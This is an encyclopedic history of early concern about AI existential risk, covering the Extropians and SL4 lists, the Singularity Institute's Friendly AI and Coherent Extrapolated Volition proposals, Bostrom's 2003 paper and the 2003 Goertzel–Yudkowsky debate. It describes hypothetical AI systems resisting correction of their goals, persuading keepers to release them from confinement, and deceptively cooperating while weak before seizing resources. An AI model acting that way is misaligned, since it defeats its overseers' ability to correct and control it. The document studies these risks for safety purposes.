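# Early concern about AI existential risk and its dealings with artificial general intelligence researchers, 1999–2016

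## Who was worried, who was building AGI, and where machine learning stood

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A war that kills millions but leaves survivors able to rebuild usually doesn't qualify. People suggested that artificial intelligence (AI) might be such a risk before the term existed, but few professional AI researchers wrote about it between about 2000 and 2008. Most people who wrote about it then were on transhumanist mailing lists, where enthusiasts discussed how technology might overcome the limits of human biology. Others worked at the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, or in philosophy at Oxford.

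The researchers who most often answered people worried about AI risk were a handful trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that, unlike a chess program, can learn and act across many domains. Most AI researchers took no part in the exchange and worked on narrow problems with measurable answers.

### The worry before 2000

People feared that machines would take over before there were computers. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) robots kill every human but one. By the 1950s computer scientists and mathematicians were raising the possibility too. Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics,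 warned in 1960 that anyone who gives a fast machine a purpose should be sure it is the purpose they want. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the feedback process in 1959 that he later named the intelligence explosion. In 1970 he explained that an off switch might not help, because the machine could recommend its own operators, pick older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. Luke Muehlhauser, later head of the Singularity Institute, collected many of these passages in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline that runs to 1993. That year the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that confining a superhuman machine was impractical. None of these warnings started a research programme. Burden (2023),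 in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls most thinking on the subject before the millennium extremely speculative, with no formal framework or observations to support it.

Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines, and the machine it designed would be a better designer still. His argument doesn't establish how fast this would happen. If an AI needs a year to design a successor that works twice as fast, and each later step is equally hard, the next step takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole series takes less than two years however many generations it includes. If each step is instead twice as hard as the last, the added difficulty cancels the added speed, and every generation takes a year.

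People on the mailing lists distinguished between a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for anyone to intervene, as when a program matches a good engineer on Monday and surpasses all engineers by Friday. A soft takeoff leaves time for tests, correction and law, as when each new version takes a year and regulators can study it before the next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the self-taught researcher at the centre of the Singularity Institute, was already arguing about takeoff speed with the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel in 2000. In a message that October, Yudkowsky wrote that Goertzel imagined an AI that grew slowly and "still operates within the context of a human economy". Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was likelier or, failing that, that it made sense "to overdesign for that scenario". The second argument can hold even if a hard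 takeoff is unlikely, provided that being unprepared for one would be much worse than being unprepared for a soft takeoff. But overdesigning takes extra work and time, which looks wasteful to a builder who expects to correct mistakes along the way.

### The lists, the Singularity Institute and Oxford

Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom all drew on the Extropians mailing list, which opened in 1991. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, its members held hundreds of discussions that included ideas the three later developed in public. Most of the talk was hopeful. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known writer on the subject, expected people to keep control of human-level AI and predicted that the singularity, the point where technological change outruns human understanding, would come in 2045.

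In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) called the Extropians list the parent of a new mailing list and passed on a repeated complaint from some members that the old one had too little discussion of practical matters and what to do now. The Singularity Institute was founded a year later, and its first plan was to build a superhuman AI itself.

SL4, the mailing list where Yudkowsky's circle did most of its arguing, was running by late 2000. Its name comes from a scale of "shock levels" that Yudkowsky devised to rank future technologies by how strange they seem. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". Level four, the highest, covers the singularity and what might follow it. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described SL4 as a moderated "topic focus" list for advanced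 subjects, where newcomers should not expect others to repeat the basics.

Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans as it becomes more capable. Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, came to the same problem through philosophy. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and left open how anyone might build one.

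Much of their reasoning assumed that such a machine would have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. For each possible action *a*, an ideal agent multiplies the number for each outcome *o* by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest total. A delivery robot that scores 10 for arriving and 0 for failing will choose a road with a 90% chance of arrival (9 on average) over one with an 80% chance (8).

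Bostrom's best-known example gives a superintelligence the task of making as many paperclips as possible. More paperclips always score higher, so the machine has reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone who interferes. Burden considers the obvious fix, which is to ask for one million paperclips and then a safe shutdown. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0. After making the million, the machine is almost certain of success but never completely, since it may have miscounted or a sensor may have failed. Another count raises the probability a little, and the rule doesn't penalize counting, so the machine has reason to convert the planet into equipment for checking its total.

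The example assumes that an advanced AI would have a utility function, but this was unsettled. Burden points out that humans are not obviously maximisers of anything and often act on anger or sadness, so human-level intelligence does not require a utility function.

Outside these circles the subject had a poor reputation, even among people who took extinction seriously. The astronomer Martin Rees, whose *Our Final Century* (2003) is about threats to civilisation, placed Vinge and Kurzweil at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was one of the few people in the computer industry to voice alarm. Joy (2000) wrote in the *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his worry to a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in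 1998.

### Mainstream machine learning

Ordinary research looked very different. The *UAI maillist archive* preserves the subject lines of a mailing list for researchers on uncertainty in AI. In 2002 its members asked about dynamic Bayesian networks and estimating conditional densities, and advertised a special journal issue on Bayesian models in medicine. Work like this produces results that outsiders can check. For example, one standard test of the period measured a program's error rate in reading 10,000 images of handwritten digits that were not in its training data.

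Reinforcement learning, which matters in several of the later disputes, was part of this mainstream. In this kind of training, a system learns which actions bring the most reward. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM used it to train a backgammon program, which played against itself, received a reward for winning, and gradually learned which positions led to wins. Reward, a signal that reaches the learner, is easily confused with utility, a rule about states of the world. An agent that seeks the reward for making paperclips might gain by faking the count, which would gain nothing for an agent that values the paperclips themselves.

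Past disappointment was part of the reason for this narrowness. A 2016 review of old AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, put the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early optimism had failed. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to commercial problems. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018), however, thinks human-level intelligence was what drew most researchers into the field for its first sixty years, and that they fell short because the goal is very hard. The two accounts are compatible, since a researcher could privately hope to build human-level intelligence while publishing on density estimation. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025), a notice of the journalist Will Douglas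 Heaven's history of AGI, describes talk of the idea in the early 2000s as "crackpot stuff".

### The people trying to build AGI

Goertzel, a mathematician by training, had run the largest of the open attempts. Webmind Inc. employed up to 45 scientists, developers and testers on an "AI Engine" over three years, until its money ran out in April 2001. Goertzel (2002), in *New Novamente team members sought*, asked SL4 for help with the successor project. Novamente's eight people had implemented about a fifth of its design and divided their time between that work and data-mining products that might bring in money. Goertzel expected to finish building and testing in three to five years, or in one to two with another five or ten excellent people, but neither forecast came true.

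The same message described the finished system as "a seed AI capable of initiating a hard takeoff". Less than a year and a half after Yudkowsky had reported that Goertzel thought in terms of slow growth, Goertzel was recruiting for a project whose stated aim was fast growth. He and Yudkowsky still had different machines in mind. Goertzel wanted colleagues sympathetic to "complex, self-organizing-systems type thinking", and it is not obvious that such a system tries to maximise a single quantity.

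Peter Voss, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, founded Adaptive A.I. Inc. around his own general-purpose design. By December 2002 the company needed people to design and run intelligence tests for its system. In *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) offered them equity, satisfaction and a small amount of cash. Pei Wang, a former Webmind researcher who later taught at Temple University, was developing a reasoning system for situations where knowledge and computing time are always short.

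Marcus Hutter, then at a research institute in Switzerland, asked what a perfect agent would do with unlimited computing power. His answer, AIXI, is a mathematical definition of such an agent. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No physical computer can run it. In an exchange from the AGI researchers' mailing list, kept on Hutter's website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one contributor took the theory to confirm that general intelligence is an unsolvable problem without infinite resources, because any finite system will achieve some complex goals better than others. On that view, AIXI is a standard for comparing real designs but is of limited help in building one.

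Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel and later wrote a doctoral thesis under Hutter. Bill Hibbard, who wrote scientific visualisation software at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was closer to the worried writers than the other AGI researchers were. He wanted machines to learn human happiness as their goal, and argued for this at length on the mailing lists.

### Where the name came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud defined the term as AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They need not be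 conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud discussed Vinge's singularity and the claim that machines would escape human control, but feared an arms race more. Gubrud warned that once factories and armies no longer depended on people, who get tired and can refuse orders, rival states would have strong reasons to strike first.

The AGI researchers arrived at the term independently of Gubrud. In about 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to powerful AI, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011) that this title seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Kurzweil's term "strong AI" had two drawbacks. Its opposite, "weak AI", insulted the people who made existing systems, and philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitable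 program would really have a mind. Goertzel did not love the new name either, since no real system is completely general. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

Voss was already advertising an "AGI model (artificial general intelligence)" on 23 December 2001, in *Artificial General Intelligence Workshops*. Goertzel still wrote "Real AI" in the recruiting message of February 2002, but had switched to "AGI" by 20 May, the date of *Questions about any Would-Be AGI System*. Either the emails about the book's title were sent before the end of 2001, or Voss arrived at the phrase independently. Morhardt, interviewing Voss for an Intel podcast, credited Voss and two other people with coining it, but that doesn't settle whether the emails or Voss's use came first. The book appeared in 2007, the date given in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, though Goertzel remembered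 2005.

### One conversation on several lists

Goertzel also started the AGI list, a separate forum for people working on such systems. He dates it to 2004, but it was running by 10 May 2003, when Yudkowsky posted a reply to Hibbard on both SL4 and the AGI list. Posting to several lists at once was normal. In June 2006 Hibbard posted a message to Yudkowsky on those two lists and on the Extropy and World Transhumanist lists. Anyone who followed the AGI researchers' discussions in these years would have seen the argument about extinction, but a subscriber to the UAI list could easily have missed it.

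Some people held posts on both sides. Goertzel served for a time as the Singularity Institute's director of research, a title Fridman (2020) still mentioned when introducing him on his podcast, in *Ben Goertzel*. In October 2008, David Hart announced that the developers of OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, were moving to a new mailing list, and he signed the message from the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky doesn't fit neatly on either side. In a February 2002 message, Goertzel named him, Voss and Legg as three people on SL4 who were moving in roughly the same direction as Novamente, with projects less far along.

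## The Singularity Institute's change of plan, from building superintelligence to making it safe, 1999–2004

Yudkowsky first set out to build a superintelligence. In the late 1990s he wanted people to create one as fast as they could, without trying to choose its values, because he expected it to find the right ones. By 2004 he was warning that anyone who built one without solving the problem of its goals would probably kill everybody.

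### The argument of February 1999

In February 1999 Yudkowsky, then nineteen, and Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued on the Extropians list about whether people could choose the values of minds far more capable than their own. Bostrom thought they could, and that the values would last, because a being with a fundamental value doesn't want to change it. Yudkowsky replied on 23 February that these minds "will find their own goals", whatever goals they started with, and said he had derived this as a formal result.

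Yudkowsky set out the derivation the next day. Imagine an AI with no goals at all, which doesn't know whether anything matters. With some unknown probability *p*, at least one goal has real value. Otherwise every goal is worth exactly zero. The AI's estimate of an action *a* is then

V(*a*) = *p* × V(*a*, if something matters) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The second term is zero for every action, so it doesn't favour any of them. When the AI compares two actions, *p* multiplies the value of both, so the better one stays better whether *p* is 90% or 1%. The AI can therefore act as if something matters without knowing how likely that is. Yudkowsky expected it to work out what to do next by ordinary reasoning. If it had learned that thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, it would have a reason to think about this unknown goal, and so would have an aim that no programmer gave it.

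On 25 February Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he could write an AI that worked without initial goals, and that simplicity was a reason to leave them out. He argued that choices follow from knowledge and reasoning, so they change as a mind becomes more intelligent, and that a perfectly constant goal system is "a chimera". He suspected that superintelligences would have no goal systems at all. In his view, a programmer who wanted a cautious AI should explain to it what could go wrong. Goals imposed at start-up would need special code to protect them and might conflict with the AI's own conclusions.

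Yudkowsky (1998) had described such a clash two months earlier. He imagined an AI with a strong built-in concern for human survival and a rigid definition of "human". The AI might keep a person alive for billions of years and forbid every change that could relieve the person's boredom. He used the story to argue that programmers shouldn't set a goal, though he later used similar stories to argue that they must get the goal right.

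Bostrom objected that very intelligent people can be wicked, and that a mind might recognise what is good without being moved to do it. On 27 February he added that having goals is part of what intelligent behaviour means. Even a military commander who feels no emotion has to know what outcome he is trying to bring about. When Yudkowsky said that his own fundamental value was now to "do what is right", Bostrom called this almost empty, since it gives no hint of what to do.

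Bostrom, who also did not want heavy restraints, proposed giving the machines respect for human rights as a fundamental value and letting them revise it once they understood what they were doing. Only early systems would need something stronger. A cleaning robot, for example, could have an internal monitor that shuts it down when it hears a cry of distress. A superintelligence could still discover an objective morality if there were one, so Yudkowsky had little reason to object. He agreed that he would be happy with this outcome to the debate, though he still preferred explanation to imposed goals.

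They disagreed more sharply about extinction. Yudkowsky had promised not to let crude, selfish AIs wipe out humanity, and Bostrom asked whether he would make the same promise about superhuman ones. Yudkowsky would not, saying he was "content to let transhumans make their own judgements". He would personally oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but he thought that a mind intelligent enough to attempt it without risk of a mistake would succeed anyway.

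Yudkowsky's derivation removes the case where nothing matters, but it doesn't establish what does matter. It also assumes that the AI is looking for real value. A program that ranks actions by the number of paperclips they produce can understand the whole argument and still make paperclips, because nothing in its code connects the conclusion to its choices. Bostrom's distinction between recognising the good and being moved by it describes this gap.

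### The seed AI and the first doubt

Burden dates the founding of the Singularity Institute to 2000. Its plan was to build a seed AI, a fairly small program able to understand and rewrite its own code. Each rewrite would make it better at the next one, so the programmers would need to know only how to build the seed, not a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had described such a system at length in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and the forecasts in his *Singularity Analysis* depended on it.

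People could not easily supervise a program like this. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to have a "codic cortex", a sense for code comparable to human eyesight. Programmers inspecting a partly developed system that had mostly designed itself would be like a blind man studying a painting one pixel at a time. If that is right, they would have to make any decisions about the system's values before it started redesigning itself. In 1999 Yudkowsky took the difficulty of supervision as another reason to expect imposed goals to fail.

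Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build superintelligence partly because he feared that weapons made with nanotechnology would arrive first and destroy all intelligent life on Earth. He recalls this worry in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, one of a series of blog posts from 2008 about his early mistakes. If superintelligence was safe and everything else was dangerous, delaying it could only lead to more deaths.

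He dates his first doubt to 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he recalls thinking that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. His own theory let him dismiss that wish, because if nothing is right, ignoring it isn't wrong. But these people would have a motive to oppose his project and support a rival that respected their wish, and the conflict would do harm even if life did have meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Institute's work and presumably wanted to live.

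So he began to design a fallback morality, for the unlikely case that a superintelligence found no values of its own. To do that he had to work out how a programmer could put a moral goal into code, a problem his theory had let him avoid. Over the next few years he gave up the theory. Looking back, he found several errors in it. The cancelling argument works just as well if every outcome is worth 100 instead of zero, so there was nothing special about a meaningless world. He had also assumed that an argument able to compel any mind would be the same thing as what people mean by "right". According to a summary of *My Naturalistic Awakening*, another post in the series, he saw his mistakes when he imagined an optimization process, which is anything that steers events towards particular outcomes. Natural selection is an example, and it produces intricate organisms regardless of what is right.

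The dates are uncertain. LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* spreads the change over 2000 to 2003 and puts the final realisation in 2003. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, where Yudkowsky describes deciding to stop and say "I'm not ready", refers to late 2002. Yudkowsky wrote these accounts years afterwards and warned that he did not fully trust his memory of the old arguments. But the emails support him on the main point, since the cancelling argument appears in them much as he later described it. In December 1996 he was already calling the search for life's meaning through the singularity an "Interim Meaning", and writing that if human lives had no objective meaning, he did not, ethically speaking, care whether superhuman minds used people for spare atoms.

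### Creating Friendly AI

The fallback plan grew into a nearly book-length design, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Institute released in June 2001. Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI by its behaviour, as actions that benefit humans and don't harm them, in any system advanced enough to make plans in the real world. He ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because a self-improving system would outgrow both. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could confine such a system by force.

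The design addressed a problem with fixed goals. Suppose a delivery robot earns points for each arrival, and its programmers want to change the scoring so that it also stops for pedestrians. The robot predicts that it would arrive less often after the change, and so score lower under its current rule. A sufficiently capable robot therefore has reason to prevent the change. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would accept such corrections and keep accepting them after rewriting itself.

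Yudkowsky's design has a single top goal, Friendliness, which the AI does not treat as fully known. Its current description of Friendliness is a guess about something outside that description, and it gives rival descriptions different probabilities. An AI that wants to do what is really Friendly has no reason to resist a correction to its description, just as someone who wants to reach a harbour has no reason to resist a correction to their map. Yudkowsky called this "external reference semantics".

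In Yudkowsky's design, every other goal derives from Friendliness. The AI might try to keep its power supply running because it predicts this will help it do something Friendly. If the prediction is wrong, the subgoal loses all its value. Yudkowsky wanted to stop means from turning into ends, as they often do in people. He regarded selfishness as a product of evolution and did not expect it in an AI unless someone put it there.

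The programmers correct the AI by telling it things, and it treats what they say as evidence. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that some action is Friendly, and a programmer objects. Suppose also that programmers object to 90% of unfriendly actions and, by mistake, to 10% of Friendly ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the action is Friendly falls to

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

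and the AI drops the plan. A programmer with a worse record would move the estimate less.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to apply the same doubt to its own code. It should treat the code as an attempt to carry out its programmers' intentions, and so repair a typing error even in its goal system. It should also examine what led the programmers to their moral judgements and discount any that came from prejudice. The ideal system would do the Friendly thing even if every programmer was wrong about what that was. He also added backups, including standing rules against certain actions, exercises in which the AI had to cope with simulated faults, and a permanent record of its development.

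Yudkowsky did not define Friendliness. His usual short version was "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", which he meant for human readers and not for a young AI. He discussed an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and converts the whole solar system into computers to do it. He said that everyone who hears the story knows that this is unfriendly. The knowledge needed to judge such cases is therefore already in human minds, and an AI that fully understood it might need no special rule, but getting that knowledge into the machine is the hard part.

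In another of his examples, two political parties on an imaginary planet fight over which side of the road to drive on, but both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller can settle the dispute by finding out which side is safer. A deeper difficulty arises if two programmers disagree about whether liberty matters more than safety, because there may be nothing to measure. The AI can still treat each programmer's statements as evidence, but the design doesn't fully specify what they are evidence of.

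Some AGI researchers liked the work. Goertzel, then chief technology officer of Webmind, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. But Hibbard criticised it and proposed a goal of his own.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Yudkowsky (2004) turned against the 2001 theory in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, writing that his younger self had not come even close to getting it right. By his account, he avoided the question of what Friendliness should contain and "took refuge" in the structure of the goal system. He still thought the structure had been useful, because it gave him a language for describing an answer. The essay proposes that the AI should try to estimate what humankind would want if people were wiser and better informed.

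Yudkowsky explains the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would satisfy his decision but wouldn't help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky calls the choice Fred would have made Fred's volition. For harder questions, filling in missing facts isn't enough, so the AI should also estimate what Fred would want if he had longer to think, were more the person he wishes he were, and had matured in the company of other people. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, when he actually just hates Steve. If Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his volition does not include the murder.

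The AI makes this estimate for all of humanity and acts where the results agree, which is the "coherent" part. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of a preference to count as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted it to be easier for people's future selves to prevent something than to demand it. An 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand, would be a good reason to stop anyone destroying it but not to fill people's lives with it. Where the estimates are too uncertain or contradictory, the AI should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing.

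This procedure was meant only as a starting point. The AI would first work out what system humanity would want to run, which might be something else entirely. On SL4 in June 2004, Yudkowsky stressed that humanity's volition would be the same process that decided what the AI's own code should be, not an outside master that a separate AI tried to please.

Yudkowsky included everyone because he thought programmers had no right to a larger say than anybody else. To test this, he imagined al-Qaeda terrorists who were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Neither side could persuade the other to adopt its values, but each could advise the other to look past its present mistakes and to count everybody. Yudkowsky decided to follow the advice he would give them.

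Yudkowsky himself pointed out a weakness. He called it "a real possibility" that, even after all this imagined growth, most people would still choose to strip a minority of its rights. A reader said this made him uncomfortable, but Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the starting system, because then the programmers would be ruling the world. He also rejected giving each person a separate say over their own life from the start. A collective system could later decide to become an individual one, but he saw no way for an individual system to become collective again, so any mistake in the rules between individuals would be permanent.

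Yudkowsky suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This might stop a disaster, but a judge who vetoes whatever seems horrifying could also stop moral progress. He pointed out that even most opponents of slavery in 1800 would have been disgusted by the interracial marriages of 2000. The essay leaves this problem unresolved.

Goertzel later found the proposal too vague and too hard to carry out, and offered a modified version in the same spirit. Yudkowsky treated it as unfinished. He revised part of it two days after writing it, and said he might abandon it in 2005. The proposal contains no engineering. Yudkowsky divided the work of Friendly AI into three problems. He thought that keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory. Choosing a good goal was harder, and was the only problem the essay addressed.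 The hardest was finding any way to specify a goal that doesn't end in extinction. For example, programmers might train an AI to make humans smile. In training, the only way to get a smile is to please someone, but a superintelligence could satisfy the same rule by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky worried that people would enjoy arguing about the outcome and neglect this harder work. He announced that anyone who wanted to speculate on SL4 about what humanity's volition would choose had to donate to the Institute first. A $10 donation allowed 48 hours of speculation, and $1,000 allowed it until the singularity.

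The Institute still intended to build a superintelligence. In the same essay Yudkowsky imagines it raising the money, finding the people, solving the technical problems and switching the machine on before anyone else does. But he now wanted a theory of safe goals before anyone launched a self-improving system. He worried less about terrorists than about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with millions of dollars in venture capital, because he thought they were far more likely to succeed first. According to Burden, the Institute later moved away from trying to create advanced AI, but it isn't clear when.

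### Bostrom's paper and the paperclips

Bostrom had to change his mind less. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) built on the position he had defended against Yudkowsky in 1999. He began by arguing that nobody had good grounds for treating as negligible the chance that superintelligence would arrive within the lifetime of some people then alive, and that even a small chance deserved attention because so much was at stake.

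He then argued that superintelligence would differ from other inventions. It would do research better than people can, so it would speed up every other technology, including the design of its own successors. Getting from existing machines to human-level AI looked much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days instead of years. It could also make plans and act on its own initiative, rather than just serve as a tool.

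A superintelligence's motives need not resemble human ones. Bostrom introduced the paperclip example here, in a single sentence, choosing a trivial goal to illustrate that high intelligence doesn't bring sensible goals with it. He returned to the example later in the paper, where a well-meaning team makes a mistake in the goal system and the machine, without any malice, causes a disaster that spreads from the Earth into space.

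The example also depends on the machine being too powerful to stop. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and be able to defeat any attempt to stop it. Even on an isolated computer with only a text link, it might persuade its keepers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky played the AI in a text conversation and persuaded the person guarding it to let it out. This evidence is weak because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody could check what had worked. If several systems of similar ability developed together, or if progress took decades, people would have a better chance of noticing the paperclip machine and stopping it.

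Bostrom then explained why the first goal would last. An agent whose top goal is X would normally decline to turn itself into one that wants Y, because it judges the change by its present goal, and the change would make X less likely. A friendly superintelligence would therefore stay friendly, and a paperclip maximiser would keep maximising paperclips. Bostrom limited the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, which humans, with their competing desires, may lack. He took this as a reason to build superintelligence with an explicit goal, though the argument is less reassuring if the first superintelligence is more like a human mind.

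He concluded from these premises that the choice of the original goal might decide humanity's future, and that the goal should be friendliness, citing *Creating Friendly AI*. Like Yudkowsky, he left the exact meaning of friendliness open. He also suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had better memories, more intelligence and a very long time to think. Yudkowsky made a similar idea the centre of his proposal a year later.

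Bostrom concluded that the best course was to develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He argued that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it, so people will have to face its risks eventually. If it comes before advanced nanotechnology, it can help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Otherwise, people will have to survive the dangers of both.

Bostrom and the Institute held similar views, but they wrote for different readers. Yudkowsky's essays are long, personal and full of jokes. He calls Friendly AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" and says of careless builders that mostly "they're just gonna kill ya". Bostrom's paper is six pages long, with an abstract, keywords and qualified claims, and it appeared in a volume on decision-making from an institute for systems research and cybernetics. A philosopher could assign it to students, and Susan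 Schneider reprinted it in the 2009 anthology *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

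## The 2003 mailing-list debate on whether safe AI can be learned by building it

In early 2003 Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued on the AGI list about how to learn to make a moral machine. Goertzel expected to learn by building AGI systems and teaching them. Yudkowsky thought that a builder without a theory might see only good results until the system was too capable to correct. Legg also took part. Much of the argument concerned AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent.

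### Goertzel's case for experience

Goertzel (2002) had set out his position the previous May in an essay, *Thoughts on AI Morality*, in which he accepted much of the worry. He thought that a hard takeoff was plausible but that nobody could estimate how steep it would be. He wondered why a machine would value humans if it were as far above them as they are above sheep. He didn't expect such a machine to pick up human morals by itself, since even human societies, which share the same biology, disagree about capital punishment.

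Goertzel's remedy depended on a theory that minds are organised as what he called a dual network, in which abstract concepts sit above concrete ones and largely control them. A value system organised this way would have something broad near the top, such as valuing life, and "be good to humans" lower down as one application of it. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* put Friendliness at the top, and Goertzel expected that an AI that rewrote itself would soon rearrange such a system. He thought this kind of failure extremely likely, believed that Yudkowsky thought it fairly unlikely, and said that nobody had the mathematics to settle the matter. His own arrangement is also risky, because an AI that values life in general might favour a forest over a city if it decided that the forest contained more life.

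Goertzel divided values into easy ones, which programmers could build in, and hard ones, which the AI would have to learn. The simplest goal of his Novamente system was to keep a component called a PleasureNode satisfied. Programmers could wire the PleasureNode to respond when the system created new patterns or preserved useful old ones, because a program can measure both. They couldn't wire it to respond to human happiness, which a young system has no way to recognise. Teachers would instead raise the system's pleasure when it was around happy people, until it learned to value their happiness. Novamente had no cameras or microphones suited to this, and the team had put off that work for at least a couple of years.

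Goertzel had already learned one small lesson from experiment. An AI could in theory work out that it should keep itself in working order because this helps others, but the early prototypes needed a built-in goal of staying healthy so that they treated using up all their memory as bad without having to deduce it. He expected many more such lessons once there were moderately intelligent systems to study. He thought it was too early for any firm claim about the right way to build a moral AGI, and he called it "anybody's guess" whether taught values would survive repeated self-modification. Another subscriber to the AGI list liked his hierarchy of values but wanted people to learn how to build in the most important ones before anyone launched an AGI.

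Yudkowsky summarised Goertzel's view as a bet that an informal theory would be enough to start with and that the programmers would learn the rest as they went. Goertzel called this almost a good summary, but said it left out how uncertain he was. He thought a systematic theory might be necessary, but that no one yet knew enough to say whether it was, or even whether one could be written. He expected to find out mainly by experimenting. He said Legg had more hope than he did of learning about AGI from mathematics alone.

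### The argument from silent failure

Yudkowsky replied that Goertzel was relying on experience to find out whether he needed a theory, and that experience couldn't be trusted for this because some mistakes produce exactly the results that the person making them expects. He called this "silent catastrophic failure" and gave an example.

A programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve only at a steady, linear rate. So the programmer builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI is young, it depends on the programmer for most of its information. The programmer tells it that cooperation is in its interest, and punishes it whenever it doesn't cooperate. It learns to cooperate, and the programmer concludes that the theory works.

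In Yudkowsky's story, as the AI becomes more capable, it discovers that the programmer is wrong to think trading with humans will always benefit it more than turning them into computing hardware. It also discovers that its intelligence can grow much faster than the programmer thinks. It knows what deception is because the programmer had to cover it when explaining the benefits of cooperation. It invents a plausible theory of how selfish AIs and humans will grow rich together, and presents this as its current thinking. Then it offers to design a much better antibiotic in exchange for access to a laboratory. A year later, it has converted the whole solar system into computers. Yudkowsky thought this would really take much less time, but chose a year because Goertzel disagreed with him about takeoff speed.

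While the AI is weak, it cooperates without deception because cooperation serves its goals, so watching it for longer won't reveal what it will do once it is powerful. Suppose the programmer thinks it equally likely that the AI will keep cooperating at that point and that it will stop. If both kinds of AI pass every test, a thousand passes leave the odds unchanged. But if the kind that will stop fails 1% of tests and the other kind fails none, 100 passes in a row raise the probability of lasting cooperation to about 73%, and 500 raise it to more than 99%. How much the programmer can learn from testing therefore depends on whether dangerous systems make occasional mistakes while they are still weak.

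Goertzel agreed that such a failure was clearly possible, but said he had read nothing by Yudkowsky that gave even a rough, intuitive estimate of its probability. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could prove such a thing formally, because it depends on the mistakes people tend to make. He added that every mistake about AI morality he had seen so far could lead to such a failure.

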